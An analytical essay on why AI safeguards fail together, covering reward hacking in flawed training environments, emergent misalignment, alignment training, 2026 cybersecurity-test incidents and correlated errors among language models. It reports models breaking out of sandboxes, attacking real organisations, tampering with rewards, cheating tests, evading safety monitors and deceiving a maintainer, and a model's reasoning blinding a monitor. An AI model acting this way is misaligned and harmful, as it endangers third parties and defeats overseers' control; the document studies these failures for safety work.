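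In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so we can't tell from that figure how many environments rewarded cheating.

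Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Suppose 100 environments have flaws, the monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those warnings. Then 28 flawed environments remain, including 10 that the monitors missed and 18 that reviewers wrongly cleared. Better monitors could remove at most the first 10. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, which addresses the other 18.

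### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. To study the effects of such environments, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones. In each, either monitors had caught a model cheating during an earlier run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

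Anthropic then placed the model in simulated situations where another language model produced the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated computers belonging to the company and to others. It tampered with its own reward, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

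In September Anthropic identified the model as a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 and gave figures for one simulation, which was based on an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The task had no honest solution. To get the answer, a model had to take over an internal server, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and use a stolen access token to read private data. Anthropic kept the technical steps simple so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

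The variant attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with a plausible range of 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did. The width of that range suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could be as high as about 6%, still far below 38%.

The experiment is strong evidence that concentrated training on flawed environments can make a leading model dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about smaller amounts of exposure, as in normal training, where sound environments greatly outnumber flawed ones. Comparing the model before and after the training also doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of further training. A comparison with a copy trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would do so.

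Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented worse behaviour in its production models. That is plausible, but those models also differed from the variant in other ways, including their alignment training.

### How far cheating spreads

Anthropic had already studied this kind of spread in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about ways to cheat on programming tests, using either instructions or invented documents such as news articles, then trained them in environments where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program stop and report success before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code, although the training had rewarded none of this.

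When a narrow fault spreads into broader misconduct like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models cheated consistently but misbehaved much less consistently elsewhere.

In the four runs where models learned to cheat after reading only the invented documents, the average rate of misaligned behaviour was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of that came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. The documents alone also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. For one of the two models that learned to cheat, a control version trained with the loopholes closed also became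 slightly more misaligned, so cheating cannot explain all of that model's misconduct.

The evidence is stronger for a narrower kind of spread. Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. In the most affected model, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% afterwards. Models that had rewritten the test in the puzzle now cheated by copying expected answers into their programs, so they had learned more than one memorised trick.

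Emergent misalignment has no close counterpart in RB1, because a cell passes its mutation only to its own descendants. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a reward in one environment can change its behaviour in all the others.

### Whether alignment training masks the damage

If alignment training worked like the good copy of RB1, a model could learn from some flawed environments and still behave well. Anthropic found that alignment environments can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward seeking, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards.

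A sound grader would stop the flawed environment from rewarding cheating, whereas an alignment environment leaves that reward in place and counteracts it by rewarding restraint. In one type of alignment environment, Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only for accepting failure.

How well alignment environments offset the reward for cheating depends on their share of all environments. Suppose cheating gains 0.5 points in the 10% of environments that have flaws, loses 1 point in the alignment environments and makes no difference in the rest. The average gain from the flawed environments is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. If 5% of the environments are for alignment, the average loss is also 0.05 points and the two cancel. If only 4% are, cheating still gains 0.01 points on average and continues to spread, though more slowly.

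Even a sufficient dose may fail if the model can tell the two kinds of environment apart, because it could then learn to cheat in one and behave well in the other. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar split after safety training on ordinary conversations. Their models behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when carrying out tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better.

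A developer can easily overlook the loss of such training, as Anthropic did with a later model, Mythos 5. The company trained one version with a few early alignment environments and another without them. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. In September the company said that removing the environments was a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusual degree of misalignment. The two versions also differed in a reward that discouraged unnecessary questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the environments.

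A later experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more alignment environments. It then tested for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average scores were:

| Model | Biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
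| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| With more alignment environments | 2.8 |

More of the extra training therefore seems to help. But the released model also improved after the midpoint, and Anthropic found no sign that its environments were making biased reasoning more common. The experiment therefore does not show that the extra training was masking damage from a faulty reward.

The kind of alignment training can matter more than the amount. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

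Kutasov and colleagues matched that last result with a 28th as much text by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader test of alignment, so the training carried over to situations quite unlike the examples. The quality of the answers used in training was essential. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

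The amount of data still mattered for another method, which used documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs as training data. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. This gradual effect is closer to PTEN than to RB1, although adding good examples is not the same as restoring a missing protein.

These gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but in environments that also discouraged harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the environment rewards it, and they blame the original misconduct mainly on gaps in safety training, not on a faulty reward. Their work is therefore good evidence that alignment training can generalise to new situations, but not that it can compensate for a faulty reward.

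The same uncertainty applies to much smaller training sets. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that training an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, chosen with the help of an AI researcher, brought it close to the released model's alignment scores. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

When a model behaves well after alignment training, its tendency to cheat may be gone, or it may remain but be suppressed. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined OpenAI's o3 model considers this the biggest open question about reward seeking, and argues that later training does not completely remove reward seeking. One test would be to train the corrected model again in a few flawed environments, alongside a similar model that had never learned to cheat.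 If the corrected model started cheating much sooner, alignment training had probably masked the tendency without removing it.

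## Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of 2026: a hidden misconfiguration and a model that did not stop

Flawed training environments may have helped cause the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, but the incidents also required a fault outside the models. In several cybersecurity tests, machines that should have been sealed off had internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this. In seven runs, a model reached a real organisation's systems and attacked them.

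This case fits Knudson's sequence better than OpenAI's flattering update or a grader that rewards cheating does, because one safeguard failed silently and harm followed only when another failed too.

### The safeguards that remained

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs these exercises to learn how much damage the model's skills could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the company had deliberately left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, though the models kept their safety training.

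The classifiers would have made the exercises impossible. In a longer account from September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the classifiers trigger within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Without them, an outside victim had two protections: the network's isolation and the model's own judgement about what it should attack.

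The second copy of RB1 works as well as the first, but nobody knew how well the second safeguard in these tests, the model's own restraint, would work alone. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also never tested a model on an exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its limits. In August Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

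Switching off the classifiers does not count as a hit, because everyone involved knew about it. It is more like breeding mice without p107 before studying the loss of Rb1, since in both cases the missing backup makes the next fault more damaging.

### Four incidents in seven runs

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same company.

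In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, a single run from January. Irregular had built that exercise too, according to SecurityWeek.

| Model | Runs | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
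| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company and, in at least one run, altered user records | Recognised the company as real but continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's system | Eventually recognised the company as real and stopped |

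In two of the incidents, something besides the network isolation went wrong. The internal research model lost its intended target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration had broken the command for ending it, and the model tried seven more times. This incident, in January, therefore involved two hidden faults in the test set-up as well as the model's failure to stay within the exercise.

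A working way to quit the task might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from the point where it found its target gone, this time with a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns every time.

That model may have stopped attacking by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have even odds of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might continue indefinitely.

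### Why six in 141,006 is not the failure rate

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them led to a break-in. That is one in 23,501, or about 0.004%. But the chance that the second safeguard fails has to come from runs in which the first had already failed. Anthropic selected the 141,006 because it thought a model could have obtained internet access in them, and it has not said how many actually had a live connection. The answer could change the rate enormously:

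| Runs with a live connection | Share that led to a break-in |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6% |

Even an accurate count of connected runs would be an imperfect denominator, because it can include runs in which the model found the flag quickly and had no reason to look elsewhere. Those runs provide little evidence about whether the model would leave a real target alone. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model encountered a real system that it could attack.

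Four of the six runs are also not independent of each other, because they were runs of the same exercise by the same model, Opus 4.7. The fictional company in that exercise had almost the same name as a real one, and the model mistook the real company for the target every time. Counting exercises instead of runs leaves three events. Chance has a large effect on such a small count, so three events are statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8.

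The January run brings the total to seven, but it was not among the 141,006 runs first reviewed, so dividing seven by that number would be wrong. The roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search would be no better as a denominator, because they include training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many comparable break-ins, although it depends on Claude recognising them.

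Both safeguards failed in January, and nobody knew until August. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In a retina, by contrast, the loss of both copies of RB1 eventually produces a tumour that a doctor can see.

### A British test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a separate incident for which the total number of runs is known. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so there was no hidden first fault.

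Models took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

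The 21% figure is much closer than 0.004% to a second-fault rate, because every run had internet access. If the runs were independent, the plausible range for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. But one bad run could make another more likely, since one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. "Unsanctioned action" is also a broader category than a successful break-in.

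In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The last safeguard was a human reviewer outside the test, who refused the code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow.

The challenge was also harder than intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the model's behavior, because the model sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

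The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Irregular's involvement in all four supports this explanation for the open network. But a supply-chain problem does not explain why the models attacked what they found there, since in the British case Mythos 5 also acted against real people in a test with no accidental connection.

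### How often a model fails to stop

Anthropic tried to measure the second failure directly. It built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated limits, then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time. The rate was lower for its successors, at 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

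These percentages do not predict how often the models would cause harm in normal use. Another AI system ran the simulations and tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic does not know how often a deployed model faces an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates, but a lower score does not prove that a model is safe. Opus 4.7 scored 22% and Opus 4.6 scored 21%, yet versions of both had attacked real organisations.

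The models' ranking also depends on the test. In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its results show a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

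Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped the model in the British incident. To the summary Mythos 5 was using to track its work, they added statements indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation.

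After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. With an extra section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also frequently attacked after similar additions, although they answered direct questions about the harm correctly. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to check this safeguard, and developers have to see what it does in the middle of a long task. A seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it recognised it was being tested.

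### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, so treating real systems as simulated seemed arguably reasonable. In September the company revised this judgement and attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also said that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

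Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from its run in isolation, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but the earlier context had changed how the model interpreted it.

In another experiment, Anthropic added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. This supports the charge of recklessness more directly than the model's explanations do, because its actions barely changed even though it acknowledged the possibility far more often. The model did abandon its original route when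 an added line stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

The four incidents involved more than one weakness. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and acted as if it had permission. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's site from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator reduced that share to zero.

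Anthropic acknowledges that because these replays start partway through a run, a model may continue a course of action it would not have chosen from the beginning. The replays are good evidence about what can stop an attack in progress, but weaker evidence about how often a model would start one.

Mythos 5's reasoning also made one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the transcripts less effective, much as a dominant-negative mutation interferes with the working copy of a gene. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, which claimed that everything was simulated, but about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. Other monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

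Anthropic's judgement still needs outside confirmation. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR paper, is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, so it is not an independent investigation of the incidents. The British findings provide some support because they come from another organisation's test, although its researchers worked closely with Anthropic.

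### The cost of finding a fault late

How much harm a latent fault causes depends on how long it lasts. Suppose new hidden faults arise at an average rate of a per month, and developers check every T months and repair whatever they find. A fault can arise at any time between two checks, so it remains hidden for T/2 months on average. At any moment there are about a × T / 2 hidden faults. If the remaining safeguard fails b times a month wherever there is such a fault, the number of double failures per month is about

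a × b × T / 2.

A hypothetical developer has many test environments, which together acquire one new hidden fault a month. Each faulty environment runs 200 tests a month, and in each test the model has a 0.01% chance of attacking a real system. So a = 1 and b = 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02.

| Time between checks | Average time a fault stays hidden | Double failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Half a month | 0.12, or one every eight years |
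| Six months | Three months | 0.72, or one every 17 months |

Checking the network connection every month instead of every six months cuts double failures by a factor of six. To get the same reduction from the model alone, the developer would have to make it six times less likely to attack. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5's successors improved on it by a factor of about 2.6. Checking a connection is also far easier than training a model to recognise when it should stop.

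The formula assumes that checks always find the fault, but a check can miss it, as Anthropic's first search missed a whole batch of transcripts. If each check finds only half of the faults, the average time a fault stays hidden triples, from T/2 to 1.5T. Even then, monthly checks would allow only half as many double failures as perfect checks every six months (0.36 a year compared with 0.72).

A fault present from the day an environment is set up is worse than one that arises at random between checks, because it goes undetected for the whole interval instead of, on average, half of it. The January model and the internal research model used the same open path to the internet. If someone had examined the January run promptly, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that path before the later incident. Instead, about six months passed between the January incident and the day Anthropic stopped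 its evaluations.

The second safeguard, the model itself, also changed during that time. Unlike a carrier's second copy of RB1, the model in a test environment is regularly replaced, and a new model may be more dangerous than the last. Mythos 5's rate of harmful action in the simulations was nearly four times that of Opus 4.7. If b quadrupled in the example, half-yearly checks would allow nearly three double failures a year, even though the fault in the network had not changed.

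The formula also treats b as unaffected by the first fault, which was not true in these tests. Once the isolation failed, the prompt's statement that there was no internet access became false and gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The first fault therefore probably made the second more likely, and an estimate of b from properly isolated tests would have been too low.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which reduces T to the length of a single evaluation. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution and use a monitor that can end a run as soon as a model exceeds its limits. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) goes further and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

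Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements that there is no access. An instruction remains valid if the isolation fails, so the first fault no longer undermines the second safeguard in the same way. But a single instruction at the start may not be enough for runs as long as those in these incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

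## Safeguards that fail together: software versions, language models and agent teams

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the loss of network isolation made the prompt's statement about internet access false, so one fault probably made the next more likely. Two safeguards can also fail together when neither affects the other. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s from a method meant to back up a program the way a second allele backs up a cell.

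In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions on each input and accepts the majority's output, so a faulty version is outvoted if the others work. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The method was long limited because each extra version took about as much work as the first. Language models have greatly reduced that work, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again.

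### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The method can give very high reliability only if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

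Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input roughly 130 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often.

The excess is much greater for larger groups. The individual failure rates imply that three or more programs should have failed together less than once in the million tests, but they did so 704 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

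Some versions gave others no protection. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, failed on all of them. Version 20 was right more than 99.9% of the time, so it would have looked like an excellent backup if tested alone.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs.

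Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise too far. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that calculations based on independence can overstate the value of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

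### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A theory published the year before explains why people who never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get input x wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

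average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule predicts the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two separately written programs will fail together more often than the rule predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in 26% of tosses (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), slightly more than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

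The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. Suppose one dangerous request in 30 is hard to recognise, and each of two classifiers misses 30% of the hard requests and none of the others. Each classifier then misses 1% of all dangerous requests. But 0.3% of dangerous requests get past both classifiers (1/30 × 0.3 × 0.3), which is 30 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

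Children, like inputs, have hidden differences in risk. A few carry an RB1 mutation that gives them a high risk of retinoblastoma in both eyes.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much inputs vary in difficulty, so they tried several plausible patterns. In one, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest ones. A majority vote of five versions then fails about 100 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. In another, 60% of programs fail on certain inputs. Adding versions then makes the result worse, because the majority is increasingly likely to be wrong on those inputs.

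One remedy is to have the teams use different methods instead of just working separately. Littlewood and Miller (1989) show that this is likely to produce versions that behave differently. If the second classifier in the example had trouble with a different 1 in 30 requests, the two would never miss the same request, which is better than if their failures were independent. Later testing may undo some of this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable but also more like the others.

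### Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time

Developers rarely know how hard each input is, but they can count how often two safeguards fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p1 and p2, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

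p1 × p2 + ρ × √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)].

A correlation of 0 means that the failures are unrelated. For two equally reliable safeguards, a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. If each fails 1% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the result is

0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307.

Both safeguards therefore fail in about 0.31% of cases, 31 times as often as the 0.01% that independence predicts.

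| Correlation | Both safeguards fail | Share of one safeguard's failures that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.80% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 0% |

The same correlation matters more when the individual safeguards are more reliable. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 raises their joint failure rate from 1% to 3.7%. If each fails 0.1% of the time, the same correlation raises it from one in a million to about 300 in a million.

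Correlation is also harder to measure for very reliable safeguards. To be 95% confident that two of them fail together less than once in a million cases, a developer would need about three million representative tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

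Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more safeguards, knowing the correlation between every pair still isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails 1% of the time and each pair fails together 0.3% of the time. All three might never fail at once, in which case the third catches everything that gets past the other two. But the third might also fail whenever the other two do, in which case adding it provides no extra protection.

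### How alike language models' mistakes are

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, and 0.26 for models from different families.

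Pairing models from different families only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. But the models' verdicts were wrong about a fifth of the time, so many shared errors would have occurred even without any correlation. For two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures by about 27%, from 0.37% to 0.27%. Choosing a monitor from another family could therefore be more useful than the experiment suggests, if rare failures are correlated to a similar degree.

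Larger groups of models run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

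9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model did better than the majority vote.

Kohli found that the difficulty of these items, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may only be a minority opinion, but evidently the models also all fail on some items that people largely agree about. A human reviewer may therefore be a better partner for a model than a second model, although Kohli did not test that combination.

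People's errors also seem less alike than language models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' correlations are not suitable for the safeguard formula, because an unforeseeable event makes all good forecasters wrong in the same direction. But that applies to people too, so it doesn't explain why the models' errors are so much more alike.

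When one model checks another and both give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This does not mean that better models are wrong together more often, since they also make fewer mistakes.

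The rate was even higher on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

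Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but even the low end of the plausible range, 3.0%, is above the prediction. Multiplying the language models' failure rates would have greatly underestimated how often they all fail.

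None of these studies measured how often safeguards miss the same attack. An attacker who can try thousands of inputs will look for one that defeats every safeguard, so failures could be more correlated under attack than on ordinary questions. Safeguards that rely on the same information can also fail together without an attacker, as OpenAI's training reward and A/B test did when both relied on users' approval of GPT-4o.

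### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. Nobody can measure how these methods would perform on systems that do not exist yet, so they compare the conditions in which each might fail. They chose seven techniques. Two are training with human feedback and training with AI feedback. The others are:

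- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes it will do better than its teacher.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.
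- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger one.

This is their assessment of which techniques might fail in each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
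| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misconduct | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
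| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Models generalise badly from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | – |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable in the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable in five of them. These are also the three techniques that cost developers least. A company that combined all three would have three layers that might all fail in any of those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination, because bad generalisation is the only condition in which the table marks both as likely to fail.

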